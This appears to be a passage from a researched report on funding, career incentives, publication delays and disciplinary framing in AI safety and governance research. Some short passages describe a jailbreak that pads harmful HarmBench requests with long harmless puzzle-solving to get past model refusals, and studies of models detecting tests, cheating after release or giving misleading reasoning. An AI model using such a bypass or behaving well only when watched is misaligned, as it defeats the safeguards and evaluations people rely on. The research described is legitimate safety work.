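### The Challenge Fund and the change of name

AISI opened the £5m Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, a few weeks after it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* calls it the first grant fund created under the new name. The table compares the two calls.

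| | October 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Deepfakes, misinformation, cyberattacks, unexpected failures | Misuse, failures in critical systems, weak human oversight |
| Subjects encouraged | AI in health, finance, education and energy; labour markets; interacting agents | Protecting critical industries, stopping people getting round safeguards, controlling autonomous systems |
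| Who could apply | UK-based researchers at almost any organisation | Researchers at universities and non-profits worldwide |
| Benefits claimed | Public confidence, adoption of AI, economic growth | The same, plus national security |

The announcement no longer mentioned misinformation or the labour market. The new call covered loss of control as well as security threats such as hacking and terrorism. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, named alignment and human oversight as two of the main open questions in technical AI safety. The change of name therefore came with a shift in focus towards catastrophic risk.

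The name alone does not explain the difference between the calls. The first call deliberately covered only one part of the institute's work, so a later call was likely to cover the rest. The fund also welcomed proposals outside its priority areas, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*. No list of winners seems to be public, so only the wording of the calls can be compared, and press officers write that with ministers in mind.

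The fund gave £50,000 to £200,000 per project and preferred research that would not happen without its money. In principle, this preference steers public grants away from work a philanthropist would pay for, but applicants can hardly prove that nobody else will fund them and have little reason to look hard for another funder.

### The Alignment Project

AISI launched its largest scheme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025, a few days before the Challenge Fund closed on 1 August. The project covered two questions about loss of control: how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them at all.

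The Alignment Project's first budget was just over £15m, and later contributions, including OpenAI's, raised that to £27m. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists AI companies, public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, venture capitalists and philanthropies as backers, but not Coefficient Giving. Five of the seven advisers work at universities, and a sixth, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, one of Coefficient Giving's largest grantees.

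By February 2026 the scheme had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and selected 60 projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average award is about £450,000, more than twice the maximum under the earlier schemes. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* says the projects are in eight countries.

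Two of the three projects AISI chose to describe are at American universities. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead one on mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules get people with their own interests to behave well. They will adapt it to AI systems, which differ usefully from people because a developer can decide what a system remembers and forgets. At Stanford, the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Current optimisers produce capable models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli will test one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution and try to use it to steer training towards safer results.

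These grants brought in scholars whom the governance centres had not, but they did less for the centres themselves. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would accept studies of policy and international relations if they fitted its priorities. Those priorities are about how AI systems behave, so a lawyer writing on who should pay for damage would have had trouble showing that the work fitted.

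The government promised a second round for summer 2026. AISI has since closed applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $20m programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5m grant to the NSF for the programme, a quarter of the total, as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. According to a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, the call for proposals followed a year of negotiation and Open Philanthropy's support was essential (*USD20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*). This suggests that the programme might not have existed without the grant.

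NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) set out two sizes of grant, up to $800,000 over three years and up to $1.5m over four. Every proposal needed four labelled sections, and the foundation returned any proposal that lacked one without reviewing it:

1. *Components*: which parts of the system learn from data, and why those parts suit it.
2. *Rationale*: what "safe" means for the whole system, in plain language but with a precise mathematical or empirical definition behind it, and why that property is critical.
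3. *Safety plan*: the conditions under which the system should be safe, and a technique for establishing how far it is.
4. *Validation*: how the team would demonstrate the result through simulation, prototypes or real systems. The larger projects had to include an experiment on a real system.

The foundation rejected projects that made a system safer only by making it more accurate, and it excluded work on defending systems against attackers. Its examples of bad behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what people worried about loss of control have in mind. It also invited research on the inner workings of models.

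Requirements like these are hard for anyone studying frontier models to meet. An engineer can define safety for a robot arm (it never enters a given space while a person is there) and then prove or test that the arm meets the definition. Nobody has an equally good definition for a general-purpose chatbot, and the problem is worse for a model that might be deceiving its testers.

In its first awards, NSF gave $10.9m to 11 projects. Six concern robots, vehicles, power grids and other autonomous systems, three develop general methods, and only two concern generative AI. One of these two, a Harvard project from outside the university's two policy centres, aims to provide mathematical assurance that systems such as ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour in the near or long term. Open Philanthropy had contributed because it worried about advanced AI, but much of the money went to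 control engineering, whose researchers already knew how to write such proposals. This is a respectable use of the money, and some of the methods may transfer, but it suggests that an academic funder's rules can redirect a philanthropist's money, as well as the reverse.

### Federal money after 2024

The last deadline for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was in January 2024, and NSF has archived the call. In a later round of its National AI Research Institutes, NSF announced $100m for five institutes and a central hub, five times the safety programme's total budget. The listed subjects were mental health, new materials, science education, drug development, and collaboration between people and AI. The institutes may well do some work on reliability, but none has safety as its theme. NSF cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in the announcement. By then, the administration's freeze on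 Harvard's grants had shown universities that they could lose federal money for reasons unrelated to their research.

Safety research returned to federal grant programmes under another name in June 2026, when NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge. According to NSF, the programme has three areas: making models' behaviour understandable to their users, controlling models, and making them resist deliberate attack. The 2023 programme had excluded the third area. The second includes groundwork for keeping "meaningful human control" over more capable future systems, so researchers who study loss of control could apply if they were comfortable working on national security.

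The process gives universities little say in choosing the questions. AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped set 15 research challenges, and university teams will propose ways to meet them. The organisers plan to revisit the list every six months. *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a summary by the consultancy EverGlade, lists expected project budgets of roughly $750,000 to $3m or more and durations of no more than a year. These budgets could fund a large team, but a year is too short to train new researchers.

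Universities are nonetheless interested. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its request for information. In August 2026, GovSignals, which hosts the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

### Canada, and a German institute with British money

Canada's government gave C$27m to CIFAR, a research organisation that runs much of the country's AI strategy, to manage a research programme for the new Canadian AI Safety Institute (CIFAR). The programme's co-directors said at the start that it would deal with known and emerging risks before any longer-term threat to humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

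The first ten grants, announced in June 2025, were worth C$100,000 each for one year. They covered misinformation, foreign interference, the private data that models memorise and, in a project led by Yoshua Bengio, the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions (iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*). The programme therefore included some work relevant to loss of control from the start, regardless of its directors' stated priorities.

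Canada expanded its funding to the social sciences and humanities in October 2025, when CIFAR opened a call only for projects led by scholars in those fields (*Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, 2025). A later group of eight projects includes work on Indigenous peoples' control of their data and on how to certify AI for professional roles (CIFAR). CIFAR also put C$1m into Britain's Alignment Project, which supports four Canadian projects (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Two of these are by statisticians at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta. According to Amii (2026), Linglong Kong will test ways to correct models that learn to cheat after their release, and Bei Jiang will use the statistics of rare events to estimate failures that ordinary tests miss.

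The Canadian scheme's rule about who could lead a project is the part most worth copying. Social scientists can join technical projects anywhere, but usually after a computer scientist has chosen the question.

Three research group leaders at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, have a two-year award from the British government, through the Alignment Project, to study whether models can detect when they are being tested. It pays for five researchers to work full time (ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026)). A model that behaves well only during tests would undermine much of the testing that governments and companies now rely on. Two of the three leaders joined the institute in September and October 2025 and were still building their groups when they received the award.

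### What a one-year grant can hire

The British systemic grants and Canada's first grants both ran for a year. A new postdoctoral researcher at Oxford earns about £49,000 and, with pension and tax contributions, might cost the university £65,000. A £200,000 grant could pay for two of them, with about £70,000 left for part of a professor's time, travel and overheads. The tighter Canadian grants were each meant to support up to two postdoctoral researchers, according to Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. Split between two researchers, a grant provides C$50,000 each and leaves nothing for other expenses.

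Time is a bigger constraint than money on a one-year grant. If hiring takes three months, the new researcher has nine months left and must soon start looking for another job. It therefore makes sense for a professor to use people she already employs, or to extend a contract that is about to end. These grants can keep researchers in the field but seldom bring in new ones.

AISI told applicants to the Alignment Project that it would support doctoral students while they worked on a project but did not intend to cover a full four-year degree. Of these schemes, only the 2023 American programme, which lasted up to four years, could have allowed a professor to promise a student funding for an entire doctorate.

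Other rules of the Alignment Project favour people with secure jobs. The lead applicant must have an employment contract that lasts as long as the grant, so a researcher with eight months left on their contract cannot lead a one-year project. If the lead applicant moves to another university, the agreement ends. AISI also does not pay for training, because it expects teams to have the skills already, so a political scientist who wants to learn how to evaluate models would need other funding.

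The Alignment Project pays all eligible costs, including a share of rent and administration, so a university should have less of a shortfall to cover than on a grant from a research council or Coefficient Giving. However, AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once the team has reported on its progress, so the recipient has to pay salaries first. This is a nuisance for Oxford and could be an obstacle for a small non-profit.

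### Whether public money widened the agenda

Public funding broadened research on AI's effects on society, but on catastrophic risk it mostly followed philanthropy. Under its governance call, Coefficient Giving would almost certainly have turned down a study of AI in Ulster's courts or of training for union members, because neither has much to do with global catastrophe. Britain and Canada were funding such work before the Humanity AI foundations announced their coalition.

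Philanthropists usually funded research on catastrophic risk before governments did. Open Philanthropy had been funding work on advanced AI for years before NSF opened its programme. The Alignment Project supports LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, to build a "Scientist AI" designed to have few aims of its own. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists a project intended as a step towards a "Cautious Scientist AI", apparently the same idea. Schmidt Sciences also backs the Alignment Project, so it is artificial to ask whether government is following philanthropy or the reverse.

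Government funding changed who took part. Bergemann and Morris had distinguished careers in economics that did not involve AI safety, and open competitions with hundreds of applicants are more likely to reach such people than a funder's own contacts are. Public money also brought in researchers from more of the existing disciplines, some of whom, such as the control engineers, reframed the problem as they took it up.

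Government funding did much less for the neglected questions in governance. None of the 20 systemic grants or NSF's first 11 awards has a title about liability, open model weights or checking whether states keep their promises on AI. This is odd, because governments write liability law and would be the parties to any treaty, whereas philanthropists can only hope that governments will read the research. Coefficient Giving had at least listed liability and international agreements among the subjects it would fund.

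Ministers' stated reasons for the grants may partly explain this. Peter Kyle, the British minister who opened the systemic scheme, said his focus was on speeding up the adoption of AI, and that public trust was central to it. Canada's government likewise hoped that safety research would make businesses more willing to use the technology. Research that makes a system more reliable serves that purpose better than a study concluding that companies should pay heavily for the harm their models cause, or that hospitals should wait before adopting AI. Scholars who read the calls for proposals could see this.

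## Hiring, tenure and the delay of publication

A one-year grant for AI safety research can run out before a journal publishes any of the results, which matters most to researchers on short contracts. They choose topics partly according to what appointment committees count and how soon a paper can appear.

### What counts towards tenure

An assistant professor at an American research university usually has about six years to earn tenure. Her department asks senior scholars elsewhere to assess her research, votes on the case and sends it to a committee for the whole university. Research normally counts most, followed by teaching and "service", which covers anything from running a seminar series to advising a state legislature. Computer scientists get full credit for papers at selective conferences, while scholars in most other fields in this comparison are expected to publish articles or books.

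A report for a government usually counts as service, even if the research took a year. A young professor who spends that year on it may please a ministry but still have nothing that the outside scholars know how to compare with other candidates' work. She does better with a question that those scholars already recognise, that will yield several papers, and that will still matter when the papers come out. Of the eight questions used to compare the centres, liability fits this description best, because the law of compensation changes slowly and many specialists can write tenure letters. Testing a particular model for dangerous capabilities fits it badly outside computer science. Most of the centres have still neglected liability, so promotion rules cannot be the main reason they neglect it.

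### What the British assessment counts

British academics also work under the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which expert panels grade each department's research every several years. The grades determine how much core research funding a university receives. The next round, REF 2029, gives 55 per cent of the weight to contributions to knowledge (mainly publications), 25 per cent to engagement and impact, and 20 per cent to strategy, people and research environment. According to Coe's *Everything you need to know about REF 2029*, an earlier plan gave people and culture 25 per cent, so the revision favoured publications.

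Under the guidance from REF 2029 (2025), departments submit outputs from January 2021 to December 2028, along with case studies of their research's effects outside universities. The outputs need not be journal articles, and NCCPE (2026), a body that advises universities on public engagement, describes a broader range of eligible work than before. A policy report could therefore serve both as an output and as the research behind a case study.

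The University of York's *REF 2029 condensed guidance* says the effects must fall between August 2020 and July 2028, but the research behind them can date back to 2008. In principle, Oxford could still claim credit for a policy change in 2023 that grew out of Dafoe's 2018 agenda, although his team left in 2021. NCCPE's *Supporting your preparations REF 2029* (2025) reports that the research no longer has to reach two stars on the REF's four-star scale. This helps centres whose most influential work is a briefing. Universities UK adds that the minimum number of case studies has fallen to one, so a small department with a good case on housing policy may no longer need one from its AI researchers.

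A case study has to describe a change that has already happened. A researcher who helped draft a disclosure law can point to the law, but one who worked out how states could verify an AI treaty has little to report until states want one. Nobody can document a catastrophe that research helped prevent. The American system gives less formal credit for influence than the British one, which gives a good deal, but mostly for influence on questions that governments have decided to act on.

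The REF also affects people who change jobs. According to Universities UK, outputs can follow their author to a new employer ("portability") only if they are long works, and only for five years. A postdoctoral researcher known for short papers on AI policy can show them to an appointment panel, but her new department probably cannot submit them to the REF.

### How long journals take

Björk and Solomon examined 2,700 papers in 135 journals for *The publishing delay in scholarly peer reviewed journals* (2013). Papers in business and economics took an average of 18 months from submission to publication, twice as long as those in chemistry. Delays were shortest in science, technology and medicine, and among the longest in the social sciences, arts and humanities. Most of the variation in the time before acceptance was between articles in the same journal, so an author can do little to shorten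 the wait by picking a fast journal.

Editors cause only part of the delay. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog found that at three economics journals, a paper near the median spent about a year with editors and referees and another year with its authors. In the slowest tenth of cases, authors kept the paper for more than two years. In biomedicine, the data scientist Daniel Himmelstein found that the median time from submission to acceptance had stayed at roughly 100 days for 30 years, according to Physics Today's *How long does it take to publish a research paper*. At *Nature*, the time had risen from 85 days to 150 in a decade.

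These figures count only the time after the author submits to the journal that eventually publishes the paper, so they leave out months lost to rejections elsewhere. An economist who expects the median delay of about two years and needs a paper accepted by the end of her sixth year has to submit it by the end of her fourth.

### What a delay means when AI improves quickly

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete with about a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during a twelve-month publication delay. A paper about systems that can complete two-hour tasks would then appear when the best systems could complete 16-hour ones.

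METR estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that task length doubled every 89 days. At that rate, it doubles about 4.1 times a year (365 ÷ 89) and grows about 17-fold, so the two-hour tasks would have become 34-hour ones. The table applies both rates to the measured delays.

| Delay | Example | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | Biomedicine, to acceptance | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |
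| 9 months | Chemistry, to publication | 4.8 times | 8.4 times |
| 12 months | Worked example | 8 times | 17 times |
| 18 months | Business and economics, to publication | 23 times | 71 times |
| 24 months | Three economics journals, median | 64 times | About 300 times |

The two rates come from different data. METR calculated the 89 days from models released since 2024. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and these lower values imply slower doubling. The four-month figure comes from later readings, including one by AISI based on tasks that systems complete 80 per cent of the time. The choice of period matters even more, since METR's doubling time over the whole series since 2019 was about 196 days, and at that rate a year's delay would mean a factor of only 3.6.

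A system that completes tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Papers also age at different rates. The trial with 153 beginners tested mid-2025 models, which were already out of date when the results appeared. An argument about who should pay when an AI agent causes damage could wait two years for publication and still be almost as relevant.

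### Preprints, policy briefs and law reviews

The quickest way round the delay is a preprint, a paper posted publicly before peer review. Most preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science go to arXiv. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, cites several studies which found that most papers change little through peer review, but he adds that inserting the word "no" is a tiny change with large consequences. Readers of a preprint cannot tell whether it needs such a correction.

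A preprint can also help its author's career. A commentator in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* argues that in computer science and AI, a complete paper on arXiv can itself confer status. Posting preprints is not universal in computer science, however. *TopVenues* (2026) compared 2,537 papers at four leading computer security conferences with the preprint record and found a match for only 29.2 per cent. It matched papers by similar titles and a shared author, so it will have missed some whose titles changed.

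Policy briefs, such as Georgetown's report on automated AI research, come out much sooner than most journal articles, and officials are more likely to read them. They mainly disadvantage authors who want academic jobs, because a brief usually counts for less than an article and no outside referee has approved it.

American law reviews can accept an article within weeks, and law schools count it fully towards promotion, though editing takes several more months. Authors may submit to many reviews at once and use an offer from one to press a more prestigious one for a quick decision. Students edit most of these reviews. They can check every footnote, but few of them can tell whether a claim about what a model can do is right.

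### arXiv's restriction on reviews and position papers

Since 31 October 2025, the preprint server arXiv has considered computer science review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after they pass peer review at a journal or conference (*Attention Authors*, 2025). arXiv blamed AI tools for making papers without new results "fast and easy to write", as 404 Media reported. It also said that it had never officially accepted either type and that moderators had let them in at their discretion. According to The Decoder, research papers on the social effects of technology can still be posted without peer review.

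Much of the writing on AI governance is review or argument. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues for a set of rules, and MIT's risk repository began as a review of existing lists of risks. Under the new practice, both might have had to wait for peer review.

In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) estimated how much of the field the rule could affect. They used an existing language model to classify about 138,000 computer science papers from their titles and abstracts. The model classed 49.2 per cent of papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category as reviews or position papers, compared with 2.4 per cent in computer vision. The share was 59.7 per cent for papers that OpenAlex, a research database, labels "Safety Research", though that label is not specific to AI safety.

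These are projections from papers arXiv had already posted, and Elazar and Antoniak could not obtain data on rejections. A moderator might well treat some of the papers their classifier called position papers as research. But a contact at arXiv told them that its first filter also uses only the title and abstract, and that a person then decides on any paper it flags. A governance paper whose abstract opens with "we argue" is therefore at some risk, whatever evidence it contains. Sigurðsson says new authors get a closer look than established ones, which may make it harder still for lawyers and political scientists to post to arXiv for the first time.

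The rule may also miss most papers that contain AI writing. Elazar and Antoniak found signs of it in 43.3 per cent of computer science review papers from 2025 and 23.3 per cent of other papers, but there were so many more of the other papers that they included almost six times as many suspected cases. These estimates are based on abstracts, and only 57.9 per cent of the papers flagged from their abstracts were flagged again from their full text.

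*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) raises a more theoretical objection. In its model, readers rely on an AI summary of the literature, and AI reviewers reject some papers that disagree with the AI. When the AI is wrong, the summary is still correct as long as the share of papers that merely repeat the AI's answer stays below 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*)), where *q* is the chance that a careful paper is correct and *r* is the chance that reviewers accept a dissenting one. If *q* is 0.9 and a server accepts everything, the limit is 44 per cent. If reviewers reject half of the dissenting papers, it falls to 26 per cent. Requiring peer review would introduce this filter to the server. However, the calculation leaves out moderators' time, and a flood of AI-written papers would also raise the share that repeats the AI's answer.

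arXiv has since tightened its rules for everyone. From July 2026, authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist, risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). Submissions reached 40,363 in September, almost double the figure two years before, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports. In October arXiv capped each submitter at two papers a month and three under consideration at once, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. Few governance researchers write that much, so the 2025 rule probably affects them more.

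Authors can still post a review on their centre's website or on SSRN, a preprint server popular with lawyers and economists. Machine-learning researchers are less likely to see it there, which matters if the review is meant to persuade them to work on a problem.

### Position-paper tracks

Some machine-learning conferences now referee position papers in a separate track, and an accepted paper meets arXiv's condition. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has usually taken submissions in May and announced decisions in September. That wait of about four months is much shorter than at most journals, but an author who wants to submit in June must wait almost a year for the next deadline.

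The track has attracted the same kind of submission that overwhelmed arXiv. For 2026 the chairs required authors to write their papers largely themselves, then ran all 969 submissions through a commercial detector. The detector flagged every section of text in 28.2 per cent of them (NeurIPS, 2026). The chairs rejected 178 papers without review and asked for proof, such as a version history, that people had done the substantive work on another 123.

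The chairs set cautious thresholds and tested the detector on passages from ten papers written before ChatGPT. It flagged none of them after light AI editing, but ten papers is a small sample for a decision that affected 301. The chairs also classed AI translation as only borderline acceptable, so a researcher who drafts in Chinese and translates with AI takes a risk that a native English speaker does not.

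### Researchers who leave

Researchers can also avoid publication delay by moving to companies or governments, where staff can act on a finding without publishing it. Several people from the centres in this comparison have made this move. Dafoe went from Oxford to Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who helped to build his Oxford team, went to OpenAI and then became AISI's chief technology officer. Jason Matheny left Georgetown's CSET for the White House, as did his colleague Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden administration on AI. David Krueger, co-author of the critique of evidence-based policy, was an assistant professor at Cambridge and joined AISI's founding team before moving to Montreal.

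Pay is one attraction of jobs outside universities. AISI's adverts in 2025 offered research staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000, while postdoctoral researchers at Oxford start on about £49,000. Stanford's AI Index for 2024 reported that 70.7 per cent of people who finished AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2022 went into industry and 20 per cent into academia. In 2011 each share was about 41 per cent. Those graduates are mostly computer scientists, and no comparable count exists for governance researchers, who have fewer company jobs open to them.

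Researchers have reasons besides money to leave for companies. A company's own staff can study models before release, which outsiders rarely can, and a researcher whose contract ends in a year gives up little security by leaving. One purpose of CSET's programme is to move people into government. The public loses more when a researcher joins a company, because the employer decides what she may publish. Miles Brundage, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before joining OpenAI, left the company in October 2024 and gave greater freedom to publish as one of his reasons. He later founded a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, rather than returning to a university.

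### Slow questions and unpopular ones

These delays are one argument for dividing the work. Universities train people over four to six years, publish slowly and reward lasting results, so they should study foundational questions, such as how to verify an agreement or when an AI developer should be liable. Government institutes, companies and think tanks should test newly released models. Dafoe's agenda is a good example of what the slow approach can achieve, since researchers are still working on its verification questions eight years later.

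University researchers have also done urgent work well. Stanford's team scores companies' transparency within months, and the California report took about nine months from the governor's request to the final version. Neither project depended on journal publication. The California report's leaders from universities were a senior professor and a dean, who could spend months on it without worrying about promotion. The position of junior staff seems to hinder urgent work more than anything inherent to universities.

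Defenders of the academic system reply that tenure exists to protect unpopular work, which in 2015 included most research on AI catastrophe. The best evidence partly supports them. *Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines and found that they produced more novel, riskier research after tenure. They also produced fewer highly cited papers, and in fields without laboratories, such as sociology, they published considerably less. AI governance draws heavily on such fields.

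Tenure protects a salary but not project funding. Collison, Cowen and Hsu (2021) surveyed the scientists funded by their rapid grant scheme for Covid-19 research. In *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*, they report that 78 per cent would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding as they liked. Most were biologists with expensive laboratories, so a law professor who needs only a library may be freer than they are.

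A university post without tenure can give some protection against outsiders, as Helen Toner's did in her dispute with OpenAI's chief executive, but it gives much less against the university itself. After Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, the institute's researchers had to find other jobs, while a tenured professor elsewhere with the same interests could carry on.

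## How disciplines reshape the questions

Academics who want to study frontier AI usually have to frame their questions in terms their own discipline recognises. For example, researchers in at least four university departments could reasonably ask how to keep advanced AI within agreed limits, but each department narrows the question and often leaves out the part that another studies.

### One question in four departments

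A computer scientist needs a limit that can be tested. One common limit is that a model should refuse harmful requests, and some earlier research suggested that models which reason at length before answering are better at refusing. For *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative took requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and padded them with long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving. This got past the refusals of GPT o4 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet 94 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 99 per cent of the time, and Grok 3 mini every time. Other researchers can repeat the experiment, and developers can try to fix the fault. But the experiment cannot show whether HarmBench contains the right requests, or whether the answers would have been much use to a criminal.

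Computer scientists also borrow the safety case from older kinds of engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews how researchers build safety cases and excludes general work on AI ethics or governance that has no clear link to them. The exclusion is sensible for a review, but while readers will learn how to support a claim that a system stays within its limits, they probably won't learn much about who should set those limits.

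Lawyers can already enforce limits by making people pay for the harm they cause. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026), by a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, compares the usual approach to an umpire who calls foul when a system has misbehaved, and proposes that law should also be a coach. AI systems could learn from statutes and judgments, which record centuries of attempts to govern how people treat one another.

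Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges. A judge with a new case looks at the statutes, then at precedents (earlier decisions), and tries to extend their pattern to the new facts. Caputo argues that a language model works similarly: the training data are its precedents, the user's prompt is the new case, and the output is the ruling. Sometimes the precedents support several rulings equally well, and the judge has to choose between them on grounds of justice, policy or principle. Developers have the same difficulty, because the most probable answer to a prompt may be dangerous, such as a recipe for anthrax.

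Caputo then pairs two theories of law with two methods of alignment. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges should interpret the law in light of the principles that best justify it, a view Caputo discusses alongside Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, describes legal reasoning as analogy between cases, which lets judges agree on a result without agreeing on a theory. Caputo connects this with methods that guide a model using a collection of decided cases. Developers face much the same choice between principles and cases as lawmakers do. A principle covers situations nobody foresaw, but people can disagree about what it requires, whereas a decided case is clear but helps only if the new situation resembles it.

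The comparison is weakest when it comes to giving reasons. A judge explains her decision, later courts rely on the explanation, and a higher court can reject it. But *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by other researchers at Caputo's centre, argues that the reasoning a model writes out can be misleading. A model could therefore produce something that reads like a judgment without revealing why it acted. Judges may rationalise too, but appeal courts have developed over a long time to deal with that.

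Political scientists mostly treat governments as the parties that need to stay within limits. Harack's report on verification, for example, asks how states could tell whether others were complying with an agreement on AI. Incentives then matter more than engineering. However well engineers could enforce a limit, it is useless if no government will accept it. Crude enforcement may be enough if every government expects to be caught breaking the limit. Perfect compliance does not necessarily show that an agreement has had an effect, because governments may sign only what they already intended to do. If states capped training runs at a size that no country planned to reach, all of them would comply without changing their plans.

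Philosophers ask who must agree to the limits and what those who set them owe everyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), published in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, Iason Gabriel argued that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than try to identify the true morality. Caputo cites the paper for his definition of alignment.

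Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, object that AI companies design their own safety frameworks without democratic deliberation. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he were the whole of humanity. They argue that the prevailing definition of AI safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. Company frameworks typically set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control, but most set none for racial discrimination. Silva and Oduro name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions.

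This is a fair challenge to the claim that AI safety protects everybody. But Silva and Oduro also conclude that severity does not explain which harms the field treats as catastrophes, without having compared the severity of any harms. A company could reply that discrimination law already applies to biased hiring software, whereas few laws were written for AI-designed weapons. Of the eight questions used to compare the centres, the one on risk thresholds is closest to the philosophers' version, although it does not cover who would bear the risk.

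### How a new speciality forms

Scholars who don't fit neatly into a discipline can start their own venue. In July 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, the machine-learning conference, in Vancouver. The initiative reports that the workshop received 80 submissions, accepted 64 as posters and chose eight for short talks. The invited speakers included Lucilla Sioli, head of the EU's AI Office, and Cozmin Ududec, who leads AISI's research on the science of evaluations.

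An acceptance rate of 80 per cent is far higher than that of a leading conference's main programme, so a workshop paper does less for a career. But the organisers of a new speciality have good reason to accept most papers, because they first need to find out who is working on the subject. People who meet at a workshop can later referee one another's papers and write one another's tenure letters. At about the same time, the initiative was adding other parts of a speciality, including its doctoral programme and a first course on AI safety and alignment in the engineering department. The course drew a larger audience than expected.

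Legal alignment, the field of Caputo's essay, is at an earlier stage. In April 2024, Caputo searched the legal database Westlaw for "Constitutional AI" and found three results, all from one journal's symposium. The phrase is narrow, so he will have missed articles that used other words. Less than two years later, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) set out a research programme for the field. Its 17 authors include Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, Stephen Casper of MIT and Gabriel.

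Kolt and colleagues divide alignment into two problems, how to specify what AI systems should do and how to make them do it, and argue that researchers have generally overlooked what law could contribute to both. They ask which laws a particular system should follow and how evaluators could test whether it follows them in realistic settings. Such a test would turn legal interpretation back into measurement, which probably makes the subject easier to publish at a machine-learning conference. It could also lead researchers to prefer laws that are easy to test, such as speed limits, over those that are harder to test, such as a duty to act reasonably.

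The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Call for Applications* (2026) says that political scientists and other social scientists are largely absent from policy discussions of AI, although their expertise is directly relevant. The training programme offered 15 to 20 of them monthly online sessions, small groups in which to develop research proposals, and a conference in Oxford in October 2026. Applicants needed no previous knowledge of AI. Afterwards, participants could compete for seed grants and course buyouts, which pay for someone else to do a lecturer's teaching.

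The buyouts may matter more than the training, because a junior academic can learn about AI from free material online but cannot easily get a term without teaching. The suggested topics also make it easier to take part. They include international monitoring regimes, the politics of regulation, public and elite opinion on new risks, crises between states, and AI's relationship with authoritarian rule. Political scientists already publish on all of these, so a fellow can apply her existing methods to AI. Stanford's grants relied on paired leaders from different fields, whereas Oxford is trying to teach one person enough about AI to ask a sensible question alone. That person may treat AI too much like any other regulated industry, but may also notice when AI researchers describe an old problem as new.

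### Counting the papers

Several teams have counted research papers to find out what the field studies, and each first had to decide what counts as AI safety. Georgetown's CSET faced this problem when its data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), began to track the subject. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that there is no authoritative journal or category to rely on. CSET staff wrote a definition, used it to label articles by hand, and revised it several times. Statistical models then did the labelling, so ETO describes its figures as estimates.

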